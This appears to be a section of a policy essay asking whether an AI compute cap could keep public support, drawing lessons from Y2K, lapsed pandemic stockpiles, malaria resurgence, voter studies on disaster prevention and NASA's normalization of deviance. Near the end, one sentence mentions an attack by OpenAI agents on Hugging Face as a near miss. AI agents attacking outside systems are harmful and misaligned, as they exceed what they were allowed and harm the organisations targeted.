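Y2K involved a known fault and a fixed date, after which everyone could see whether the repairs had worked. An AI compute cap addresses a danger without a known fault or a fixed date, so there would be no day on which people could tell whether the danger was real.

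*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post, presents the episode as an example for people worried about advanced AI. One commenter thought the decisive advantage with Y2K was that anyone could set a clock forward and see what would happen if they did nothing. The equivalent test for a cap would be to train a model above the ceiling, which the cap forbids. Another difference raised in the comments is that a repaired system stayed repaired, so a bank could let its Y2K consultants go. A cap has to keep working every year, even though developers may be looking for ways around it.

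A bad reputation would therefore do more damage to a cap than it did to the Y2K repairs. By the time people were calling Y2K a hoax, the essential repairs were in place, so a change of opinion could not undo them. Governments could raise a compute cap if voters decided it had been a hoax. Windowing is the Y2K repair most like a cap, because it expires and somebody has to renew it. Martyn Thomas warns that nobody knows how many windowed systems are still in use and will fail when their window ends.

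Fear of blame might help keep a cap in place. Quiggin attributes the overspending on Y2K partly to decision-makers' incentives. Managers who recommended repairing systems only after they failed gained little if nothing broke, and risked blame or a lawsuit if something did. Those who ordered too many repairs could always credit the repairs for the lack of failures. Officials asked to approve a higher cap could be similarly cautious, since they might be blamed for a catastrophe that followed. But the Y2K managers had to justify their spending only until a date known in advance.

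Quiggin recommends formally evaluating preventive programmes after they end and appointing an official sceptic, like the Catholic Church's former "devil's advocate", who collected the evidence against candidates for sainthood. A cap with no end date would need to be evaluated while still in force.

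## What happened to pandemic preparedness when the threat seemed to pass?

France and California gave up much of their pandemic equipment in the years before Covid-19, and both ran short of masks when the virus arrived. The equipment had seemed unnecessary during a calm period that it couldn't have caused, because it was sitting unused in storage. These lapses therefore only resemble the prevention paradox, in which a measure seems unnecessary because it worked.

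Disease control resembles a compute cap in a way that the Y2K repairs did not, because nobody can finish it. Masks expire, ventilators need servicing and mosquitoes come back, so governments must decide again and again whether to carry on. They have stopped for three different reasons:

- The measure worked, and people did not see the harm it had prevented.
- The threat never arrived, or turned out to be mild, for reasons unconnected with the measure.
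- Money ran short or attention moved elsewhere.

The prevention paradox applies only when a government stops preparing because it doesn't see that its preparations worked. A government that stops because the threat was mild may be responding reasonably to what it saw, and one that stops for lack of money may not have reassessed the threat at all. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same case.

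| Case | Did an unseen success weaken support? | Was the threat absent or mild? | Did money or attention run short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's mask stockpile, 2009–2019 | No | Yes, but its influence is unproven | Yes |
| California's mobile hospitals, 2006–2011 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaria control, 1930s–2000s | Yes, in some countries | No | Yes, in many countries |
| Germany's Covid-19 restrictions, spring 2020 | Yes, in part | No | No, but the restrictions were costly |

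### France's masks

France's strategic stockpile of masks fell from almost 2 billion in 2009 to about 100 million ten years later, according to a French Senate inquiry into the Covid-19 response. The H1N1 swine flu pandemic of 2009 may help explain the decline. It was milder than officials had feared, and the government had bought far more vaccine than people wanted. A 2010 French National Assembly document put the number of people vaccinated at about 5.6 million.

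Politicians in both houses of the French parliament demanded inquiries. The Senate's *Rapport de la commission d'enquête sur le rôle des firmes pharmaceutiques* (2010) examined whether drug companies had influenced the government's response. The health minister told the senators that she had chosen to protect citizens' health rather than consider only the cost. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le temps des questions qui fâchent* compared their exchanges to a boxing match.

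Later officials may well have learned from this that large precautionary purchases bring trouble, but parliamentary inquiries attributed the missing masks to other causes. The stock of FFP2 masks, which fit closely and filter out most airborne particles, fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. The French Senate inquiry blamed officials for reading too much into a 2011 expert opinion and a policy that the national security secretariat drew up in 2013. François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency from 2016, told a National Assembly inquiry that the policy had made hospitals and companies responsible for protecting their own staff. At that time, the state was stocking masks only for the general public.

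The simpler surgical masks lasted longer, and the state still had 754 million at the end of 2017. But Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pénurie de masques* reported that the state had bought most of them between 2005 and 2009, and that a new standard in 2014 made many obsolete. In 2018 the public health agency declared 613 million non-compliant. That left 99 million, about 60% of which would expire by the end of 2019, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Covid-19 : les sénateurs blâment l'impréparation du gouvernement*.

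An expert report had just recommended a stock of a billion masks. The director general of health, Jérôme Salomon, instead asked for 100 million new ones "if financial means allow", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Masques, un scandale français*. According to the senators, he then ordered 50 million, too few even to replace the masks about to expire. Bourdillon thought that several people involved in the decision had not really believed masks were useful for the general population.

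France therefore lost its masks through age, a change of responsibility, doubts about their value and a reluctance to spend. The mild pandemic of 2009 may have encouraged that reluctance, but this is a guess. The state had also bought most of the masks within a few years, so they aged at the same time, and it faced the cost of replacing them about a decade after the scare that had justified the purchase.

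### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger responded to the threat of bird flu by buying three mobile hospitals, each with 200 beds, that trucks could deliver to a disaster within 72 hours. They cost about $18 million and were part of a $166.5 million cache of emergency supplies, according to ABC7 News. The cache also included 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 portable ventilators.

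No bird flu pandemic came. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* noted that since 2006 the state had suffered no catastrophe that required the hospitals. In 2011 a new governor, Jerry Brown, faced a $26 billion deficit, and the state stopped paying to store and maintain the hospitals and the supplies. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020) quotes, put the saving at no more than $5.8 million a year. That was about one dollar in every 22,000 of the state's $129 billion budget.

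Legislators of both parties agreed to the cut. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, a 2011 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned at the time that without maintenance the hospitals would be nearly useless in a disaster, because staff would first have to test and recalibrate the equipment. By the time Covid-19 arrived, the hospitals were gone. The state released 21 million N95 masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*.

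The deficit explains why California was looking for cuts, but it doesn't explain this one well, because the cut closed less than a four-thousandth of the gap. Brown's administration also didn't restore the programme after the state ran a surplus of more than $6 billion, as an opinion piece by Common Dreams (2020) complained. Annual federal grants for health emergencies to the state and nearly all its counties fell from $81 million in 2010 to $65 million in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020). Five years without a disaster and a lack of organised defenders probably contributed more to California's cut than the programme's cost did.

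A compute cap would be less exposed to this kind of neglect, because a legal limit normally stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a stockpile decays without yearly funding. But a cap also needs inspectors, and a government could cut their budget without debating the limit itself. Developers would then find the cap easier to break.

### What happened when malaria control stopped

Malaria control is a closer analogue to a cap, because the programmes did hold back a real danger. Each region has an underlying potential for malaria that depends on its mosquitoes, climate and living conditions. Epidemiologists express it as the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection would cause if nobody were immune and nobody intervened. Spraying houses with insecticide reduces infections but usually leaves this potential unchanged, so malaria returns if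 the spraying stops.

In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues searched medical databases for every documented resurgence of the disease. They counted an increase only if it lasted more than one year or transmission season and followed a period when control measures had suppressed malaria. From 927 records, they found 208 reports describing 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers independently classified every suggested cause of each resurgence.

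| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of all 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance to drugs or insecticides | 24 | 32% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most resurgences had several suggested causes. For example, migrant workers might bring the parasite into an area just as its spraying programme was running out of money.

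The evidence behind these figures is thin. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims, or 16%, came with in-depth analysis, although weakened programmes were also a cause given in 27 of those 45. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, where Cohen worked, received money to support national malaria programmes, so it had an interest in the conclusion that funding should continue. Cohen and colleagues collected only cases of resurgence, so they could not calculate how often successful programmes later lose support.

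The 91% also includes resurgences that the prevention paradox did not cause, because programmes weakened for many reasons, some of them unrelated to success. Reports mentioned a shortage of funds in 37 cases, complacency or poor management in 32, war or disaster in 17 and a deliberate halt in 17, again with overlaps. India cut malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965 with insecticide that the United States supplied. The American commitment then ended, India could not make or buy enough insecticide itself, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. In the highlands of western Kenya, spraying would have taken the district's entire health budget. In Zanzibar, American officials closed a project in the 1980s because they thought it had failed.

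In other countries, success does seem to have been the reason for the cuts. Foreign donors phased out their support for Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood tests showing malaria had fallen to 1.7%, and within six years it had risen to 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once malaria was no longer seen as a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. After Mauritius was officially certified malaria-free, it stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and malaria returned after a natural disaster. Cohen and colleagues trace most of the financial and operational threats to malaria programmes to this "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, but they do not count how many resurgences followed cuts that success had led to.

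Sri Lanka stopped spraying against malaria in 1964, following World Health Organization (WHO) guidance to withdraw spraying wherever transmission appeared to have ended and rely on surveillance to catch new cases. Its campaign had reduced malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of them from abroad. But its surveillance had weakened, and people were moving around the country for mining and farming. In 1969 it had 538,000 cases. A treaty that allowed a higher compute cap after a fixed number of years without incident could lead governments into the same error, even if nobody lobbied for it or forgot the danger.

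But countries don't always let a successful programme lapse. Cohen and colleagues found resurgences in only four of the 50 countries and territories known to have eliminated malaria. Some of those that kept the disease away, such as Taiwan, had a high potential for malaria and depended on foreign donors. Economic development and better health care can also lower that potential until a country can safely stop its programme. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (2022) likewise concludes that resurgence is not inevitable if a country has made lasting progress against mosquitoes or in access to treatment. The equivalent for a cap would be progress in making large models safe.

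Governments can also recover from ending malaria control too early. When Uganda ended a successful spraying programme, cases rose rapidly, and spraying worked again once the government resumed it. Officials could see the error in their case counts and correct it, though not before many people had fallen ill. If raising a compute cap led to the catastrophe that the cap's supporters fear, there might be no opportunity to restore the old limit. Many malaria officials had also seen the disease at its worst, and some still let their programmes decline, which is a bad sign for a cap meant to prevent something nobody has seen.

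### Drosten and the German lockdown

On 26 April 2020, the Guardian published an interview with Christian Drosten, a virologist it called the German government's "go-to expert" on the new coronavirus (Spinney, 2020, *Christian Drosten*). He complained that the "prevention paradox" had set in. German intensive care units were half empty, people were claiming that the country had overreacted, and there was political and economic pressure to return to normal. Strict social distancing had begun on 22 March, so this pressure had built in only about five weeks.

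Drosten said that Germans were looking at their own hospitals and not at New York or Spain. Germany had recorded 5,976 deaths and the United States 54,877, according to Business Insider, which comes to about 72 deaths per million people in Germany and 166 in the United States. Germans could see in the news from abroad what the virus could do, but a worldwide compute cap would leave no uncapped country for comparison.

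People who wanted shops to reopen may still have understood the danger. Drosten himself gave much of the credit to early and widespread testing, so someone could accept that the virus was deadly and still doubt that closing shops had helped much. Others could not afford to wait. Drosten received death threats, but he said the emails that kept him awake were from parents who feared for their families' future. People can stop supporting a measure because it is painful, even if they believe it works.

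Protest did not always lead to looser rules. At the end of August, some demonstrators in Berlin carried banners mocking Drosten, and many refused to wear masks. The city responded within days by making masks compulsory at outdoor gatherings of more than 100 people, according to Fortune's *Five days is long enough for a coronavirus quarantine* (2020). Officials could still easily count infections in 2020 and point to them when they tightened a rule.

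### Tabarrok's argument and the British evidence

The economist Alex Tabarrok develops a general theory of such cases in "Pandemic preparation without romance", a paper in *Public Choice*. In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he argues that the failures of 2020 resulted from ordinary political incentives rather than unusually bad leaders. Voters are short-sighted, bureaucracies are slow and officials fear blame. The problem is worst when a government avoids a disaster altogether. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, Tabarrok notes that the captain of the Titanic was blamed for hitting the iceberg, and asks who would have praised him for missing it.

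He adds that one critic of his paper had cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as a false alarm, although an international agreement to phase out the responsible chemicals was one reason the damage didn't happen. Citing a study of American voters by Healy and Malhotra, he concludes that politicians "are paid to deal with emergencies not to avoid them". Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary, described the same difficulty in 2006, in a remark recalled in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*. "Anything we say in advance of a pandemic happening is alarmist", he said, and anything said afterwards is inadequate.

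Tabarrok cites the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as evidence that this attitude shaped official planning. The Inquiry found that British planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and neglected ways to stop its spread. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry the same.

The Inquiry confirms the neglect but explains it differently. Hallett (2024), who chairs the Inquiry, blames mistaken doctrine and a flawed method of assessing risk in its first report, *Module 1 report*. The planners' worst case for pandemic influenza, 820,000 deaths, assumed that the government would do almost nothing to limit the spread. John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller, told her that this assumption caused the failure to think about prevention. In *Critical mass on pandemics*, Ball quotes the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, who says planners had concluded from the 1918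 influenza that nobody could reduce transmission enough to stop a large epidemic.

Planners who believe that prevention is impossible will neglect it even if voters would reward it. Tabarrok could reply that politicians had little reason to question such a convenient belief. Hallett acknowledges that politicians may be tempted to deal with immediate problems instead of events that may never happen. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged ministers and officials to pay more attention to prevention in 2013 and twice in 2014, to little effect. The weak response fits Tabarrok's theory, but a slow bureaucracy could also explain it.

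Another part of Hallett's report comes closer to the prevention paradox. The planners had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. They expected about 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths because they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Their influenza figure left out countermeasures, so new diseases looked far less dangerous by comparison. Hallett found that the planners did not always explain which countermeasures their risk assessments included, and that the government wrongly concluded it need not prepare for a large pandemic of any disease other than influenza. Officials assessing AI could make the same mistake if they recorded the risk with a compute cap in force and their successors read it as the risk without one.

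Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) also quotes Tabarrok on which emergency measures attract support. During the pandemic, the US government spent about $60 billion on special programmes to pay furloughed airline staff. The airlines had spent more than $100 million on lobbying the year before and knew which members of Congress to approach. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine development programme, was new and had few organised supporters. A compute cap could face a similar imbalance, because the companies it restrains already exist and know what they want, while nobody can identify the people it saves.

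Tabarrok's remedies are meant to work without lasting public attention. For instance, the government could create a pandemic trust fund of $250 billion in government bonds, with legal authority to spend it in an emergency. At 3% interest, the bonds would also yield $7.5 billion a year for routine preparation. He calls the fund something of an "accounting fiction" and expects some waste, but its managers would not have to fight for a budget during a crisis. Another $2.8–3.7 billion would pay for early trials of at least one vaccine against each of the 11 viruses that the WHO considered most dangerous in 2016. One of them was the SARS virus, a close relative of the one that causes Covid-19.

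### Support after a catastrophe that everyone saw

Preparedness can lapse even after a visible disaster, so the problem isn't only that successful prevention is invisible. The 2009 swine flu made about 60 million Americans ill and killed more than 12,000, according to an estimate Tabarrok cites. When Covid-19 arrived about a decade later, the US national stockpile held some 35 million N95 masks, many of them more than ten years old. Health workers and first responders would have needed an estimated 3.5 billion. One could object that 12,000 deaths are too few to change a country's habits, since seasonal flu can kill more in a bad winter.

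The official count of Covid-19 deaths had passed 7 million by March 2024, and the pandemic led to some reforms. The UK government added broader pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022, and Californian hospitals now have to keep their own three-month supply of masks and other protective equipment. That requirement should be harder to neglect than the state's old stockpile, because it doesn't depend on annual state funding.

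But other efforts soon slowed. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the UK government in 2021 to study how one emergency can set off another, and Hallett found no evidence of progress in the government's December 2023 update. WHO member states began negotiating a pandemic agreement while Covid-19 was still spreading but adopted it only in May 2025, without rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled those rules. Covid-19 also set back work on older diseases. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia* (2026), based on interviews with health workers and residents, lists the pandemic among the likely causes of malaria's return there, along with armed conflict and a fragile health system.

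Momentum is weak partly because people remember the response as well as the disease. Many came out of the pandemic tired of restrictions and distrustful of the officials who had imposed them. A serious AI incident might have a similarly mixed effect on support for a compute cap. It would make the danger easier to believe in, but if governments reacted with burdensome emergency measures, voters might become less willing to accept the next restriction.

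Childhood vaccination is the main example of a precaution that has kept wide support even though most people no longer see the diseases it prevents. Parents who have never seen measles may still decide that their children don't need the vaccine, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2012 that many countries had maintained high coverage long after the diseases stopped being a visible threat. They recommended that malaria programmes be run as these countries run vaccination, as a routine service with a long-term budget that does not shrink when cases fall.

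## Why do voters and officials give little credit for a disaster that was averted?

American voters reward a president's party for helping people after a natural disaster, but seem to give it no credit for reducing the damage beforehand. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, drew this conclusion from county election results, and Tabarrok relied on it to argue that politicians gain little by avoiding emergencies. Short-sightedness is one explanation, but economists have shown that perfectly rational voters could also discourage prevention, and surveys since 2021 suggest that most Americans want more of it.

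### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties. They sorted federal disaster programmes into relief, such as compensation for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, and preparedness, such as flood control, emergency training and planning for earthquakes. For each county, they added up each kind of spending over the three years before an election, along with the damage from storms, floods and other natural disasters. They checked whether the incumbent party did better in a county when it had spent more there than usual, after allowing for national swings.

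Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the incumbent party about 0.77 percentage points in that county. The table gives their other estimates, converted to the same increase.

| Type of spending | Estimated change in the incumbent party's vote | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 points | Yes |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.88 points | Yes |
| Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris | −0.09 points | No |
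| All preparedness | −0.23 points | No |

The government spent roughly $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to five cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for dealing with terrorism.

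Preparedness still appears to have been good value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the following term, worth about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of damage prevented for each dollar spent. A levee lasts for many years, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later benefits, which raised the total to about $15 per dollar after allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear.

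The $7.37 estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and governments probably carry out the most valuable projects first, so an extra dollar might achieve less.

Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Voters didn't reward even projects that began and ended within one term, so the problem wasn't just uncertainty about which president to thank for a project that took a decade. They responded to spending over three years much as they did to spending in the final year, so they weren't simply forgetting everything before the campaign. They also didn't reward preparedness when the spending was large enough to notice.

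The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money they personally receive. This is uncertain for preparedness, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went directly to individuals. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had heard about the projects.

Voters receive no payment from a compute cap. If they respond to it as they respond to flood control, a government can expect no votes for maintaining it. The comparison is loose, since a cap is a prohibition rather than a spending programme. But most Americans have at least seen a flood on the news, and they would find a catastrophe caused by a large AI model harder to picture.

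### What people say when they know about prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' opinions from their votes. Voters may want to reward preparedness but never learn that it happened, because news coverage concentrates on the aftermath of disasters. Gilens and colleagues therefore asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in a follow-up two years later.

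In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned the distinction, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

Respondents then rated a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In different versions, the governor had increased spending on prevention, increased spending on relief, or declined to increase one of them. The survey stated that the increases had required higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

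Support also stayed high among respondents who read opposing arguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents who had read only reasons for putting prevention first gave that policy an average of 0.80, while those who had also read ten reasons for putting relief first gave it 0.72.

Real votes offer some support for these answers. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures solely for natural disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%. Some votes also took place soon after a disaster, when supporters had a better chance of winning.

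The governor's 3.3-fold advantage is the most important result for a cap, and it depends on respondents knowing exactly what the governor had done, which the survey told them. The survey also defined prevention as government spending "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents did not have to judge whether the spending would prevent one. People would argue about that under a cap, because someone who likes prevention in general may still doubt that a limit on training compute prevents anything. Support for more prevention spending also fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys, about twice the fall in support for relief, although respondents in 2023 still put prevention first.

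Politicians seem to underestimate this support. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on research published in 2022, legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness. Officials who believe this have little reason to publicise their prevention work, so voters hear less about it and reward it less, which seems to confirm the belief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention.

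Voters may reward prevention they can see. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in using them. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, improved their vote by 1.9% more in counties with the programme than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, since other differences between the counties could explain it. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

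Interest in protection can fade quickly even among people who have suffered a disaster. Late in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed one answer instead of two, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it.

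### Why an official might hide a real danger

Voters may give little credit for averted disasters partly because they are uninformed. Benoît and Dubra (2007) show in *The Problem of Prevention* that an official can also lose votes by telling well-informed voters the truth.

In their model, an official who cares only about being re-elected must judge how likely a disaster is and prepare accordingly. A competent official judges the risk correctly, while an incompetent one guesses. Voters can't observe competence, but they can see what the official said about the risk and whether a disaster then happened. They re-elect her if they conclude that she is more likely to be competent than an untried challenger.

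Suppose the chance of a disaster during the official's term is either 40% or 2%, and voters consider the two equally likely. Half of all candidates are competent. The official is certain that she is competent and knows that the risk is 40%. The table shows how likely voters would then think it is that she is competent, if they took her announcement at face value.

| What the official announces | If no disaster occurs (60% chance) | If a disaster occurs (40% chance) |
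|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | 43%, so she loses | 66%, so she wins |
| The risk is low | 55%, so she wins | 9%, so she loses |

An official who knows that a danger is real has a 40% chance of re-election if she tells the truth and a 60% chance if she says the risk is low, so she does better by hiding it. If voters realise that she would call the risk low whatever she knew, they will ignore her announcement, but the country will be no better prepared.

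The voters in this example judge by results without committing what psychologists call outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. An uneventful term is more likely when the risk is low, so it is some evidence against an official who called the risk high.

An official who cares only about re-election would hide a 40% risk of extinction as readily as a 40% risk of a flood, because the size of the disaster doesn't affect the official's calculation. Benoît and Dubra admit that this motive is extreme, and a real official would presumably also care about surviving.

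They apply the argument to New Orleans, where experts knew before Katrina that the levees could not withstand a strong hurricane. Based on the historical record, a hurricane in the strongest category had a 2.4% chance of striking during a four-year term and 4.7% over eight years. A politician who neglected the levees would therefore probably have left office before anyone noticed.

An official can benefit from honest warnings if she stays in office long enough for events to reveal the true risk. This helps little when the danger is rare. If the risk is either 1% a year or zero, and she correctly warns that it is 1%, she would have to serve for about 69 years before a disaster that proved her right became more likely than not.

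The model fits the decision to adopt a compute cap better than the decision to keep one. A hurricane arrives whether or not anyone has strengthened the levees, so its absence is evidence about the risk, whereas a quiet period under a fully effective cap is not, because the cap would prevent a disaster however high the risk was. Rational voters who remember the cap would therefore think neither better nor worse of the official who defended it after a quiet period. If they forget the cap, they will treat her warnings as a false alarm.

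### When voters distrust the motive or cannot see the work

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models a different information problem, in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Voters in the model are fully rational and certain that the incumbent spends too little on disaster prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

A simplified example shows how voters can reasonably withhold credit for prevention. Suppose that a fifth of politicians would profit personally from prevention contracts and therefore favour heavy spending 90% of the time. The rest favour it only when the danger justifies it, which is 20% of the time. Voters can't judge the danger themselves. If they see heavy spending, the probability that the incumbent is self-serving rises from 20% to 53%. If they see light spending, it falls to 3%. An untried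 challenger has a 20% chance of being self-serving, so voters replace an incumbent who spent heavily but keep one who spent lightly.

Public-spirited politicians can foresee that voters will distrust heavy spending on protection, so they cut it even when the danger is real. The remaining heavy spenders are then mostly self-serving, which gives voters more reason to distrust them. Voters can therefore be right to suspect anyone who offers them more protection, even when they know they have too little.

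*Who Do You Trust?* found this kind of suspicion in an experiment where players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. Other players, acting as leaders, knew the cost of prevention and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leaders less and contributed less when the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions.

Voters might suspect officials who keep a compute cap of protecting their own agency, or of sheltering companies that already have powerful models. They might equally suspect officials who raise it of doing the AI industry a favour. Gailmard and Patty's reasoning therefore implies a looser cap only if voters are more suspicious of the officials who want to keep the cap than of those who want to raise it.

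Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a similar failure that doesn't depend on distrust of motives. Their policymaker answers to a "principal", the economists' term for a person or group that can keep or dismiss someone acting on its behalf. The principal can't see the policymaker's ability or actions, so it has to judge him by results. The principal would be better off if he tried to prevent a potentially catastrophic crisis, but if the crisis is rare enough, he works on other things that will make him look good when no crisis comes.

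The two models differ on whether publicity would help. In Fox and Van Weelden's model, voters don't reward prevention because they don't see it, so making it visible might help. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters see it and hold it against the politician. A survey by Gilens and colleagues is evidence against the second model, because respondents favoured a governor who had openly raised taxes for prevention. Respondents also considered the risk of corruption a fairly weak reason to prefer relief. But they were judging a hypothetical governor with no contracts to award or donors to please.

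Under a cap, inspection would be the work most likely to suffer from a lack of publicity, because few people can tell how thoroughly inspectors search for secret data centres.

### How repeated success wears down caution

Engineers and inspectors can become less careful even if they never think about voters. NASA had launched the space shuttle successfully 24 times before Challenger exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986. Benoît and Dubra report that estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure had ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

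Twenty-four successful flights couldn't settle which estimate was right, because even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation, found that the standards for approving a flight often became gradually less strict. Officials accepted a risk because an earlier flight had taken it and survived. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident in depth, called this decline the "normalization of deviance" and blamed organisational culture, NASA's in particular.

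Benoît and Dubra question the word "deviance", since people should become more optimistic as successes accumulate. In their model, an operator pays to test a machine that may develop a fault before each run, and more thorough tests cost more. Each period without a fault lowers the operator's estimate of the risk, so the operator spends less on testing. Whether the operator cuts testing too much depends on how strong the original evidence of danger was.

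The operator may have learned the estimated risk from an expert without learning how much evidence lay behind it. Suppose both start with an estimate of 1%. The expert holds it as firmly as if it came from 1,000 earlier runs with 10 faults, and the operator as if it came from 100 runs with one fault. After another 100 runs without a fault, the expert's estimate falls to about 0.9% and the operator's to 0.5%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they knew, but the operator's estimate of the risk is now just over half the expert's.

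The commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident found a similar change. After years in which nuclear power had apparently harmed no member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The commission wanted people in the industry to keep asking whether their safeguards were sufficient, however good the record. Benoît and Dubra doubt that anyone can stop people from drawing such lessons from their own experience. For example, an airline pilot who has never had an accident may conclude that he is unusually skilled.

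Officials running a compute cap would be in the operator's position if they inherited it without the evidence behind it. They would have even less reason for optimism than NASA had, because every shuttle flight at least tested the risk.

Exceptions to the cap would be more like the shuttle flights. Suppose regulators let one developer exceed the ceiling by 10%, nothing goes wrong, and they treat that as grounds for allowing another 10% on top. After 25 such steps the effective ceiling would be more than ten times the original, though nobody would have approved a tenfold increase in a single decision. Each harmless model would be real evidence about models of its own size.

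Other safeguards can encourage carelessness. Benoît and Dubra describe an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Operators moved a dangerous chemical into a standby tank without knowing that a heating blanket would switch on. They left the temperature gauges unchecked, several warning systems failed, and the tank blew. Nobody died, partly because the weather was favourable. Benoît and Dubra suggest that the operators didn't check the gauges partly because so many other things had to go wrong before one lapse could matter.

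A near miss like this supports opposite conclusions. A manager could say that the plant's many layers of protection worked, or that only the weather prevented deaths. People could disagree in the same way about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Inspectors who rarely find a violation may also stop looking carefully. In experiments, people watching for a signal do worse when it seldom appears, although most of those experiments lasted no more than two hours. In a 2001 study at 500 swimming pools, only 9% of lifeguards spotted a submerged mannequin within ten seconds, and 43% within thirty, though the study doesn't prove that a shortage of emergencies caused the lapses. An inspector enforcing a well-obeyed cap might search for years without finding an illegal training run, and would still need to notice the first one when it happened.

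### Which pressures would reach treaty negotiators

Voters don't elect the diplomats and technical experts who would negotiate changes to an international cap, so the electoral incentives that Healy and Malhotra found would affect these negotiators only through the governments that instruct them. Those governments respond to such incentives. In the American data, counties that had given the incumbent party one percentage point more of the vote at the previous election received about 1.8% more relief, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern. A president who expects no votes for maintaining a cap might tell his negotiators to trade it for something voters would notice.

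Public support for prevention could reach negotiators in the same way, but only if their political leaders knew about it. The finding that legislators underrate this support gives some reason to doubt that those leaders would know.

Fox and Van Weelden's argument applies more directly, because their principal doesn't have to be an electorate. It could be a minister deciding whether to promote a negotiator. If the minister judges by visible results, such as a trade concession or a signed agreement, the negotiator has little reason to work on inspection rules that matter only in a rare catastrophe. Benoît and Dubra's official could likewise be a scientific adviser whose warnings a minister later compares with events. If the adviser calls for a lower cap, the government refuses, and no disaster follows for four years, the adviser's reputation may suffer even if the warning was correct.

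The gradual loss of caution does not depend on a principal. It could affect a treaty body's technical staff however secure their jobs are, and staff turnover might make it worse, since each new group would know less about why the limit was set.

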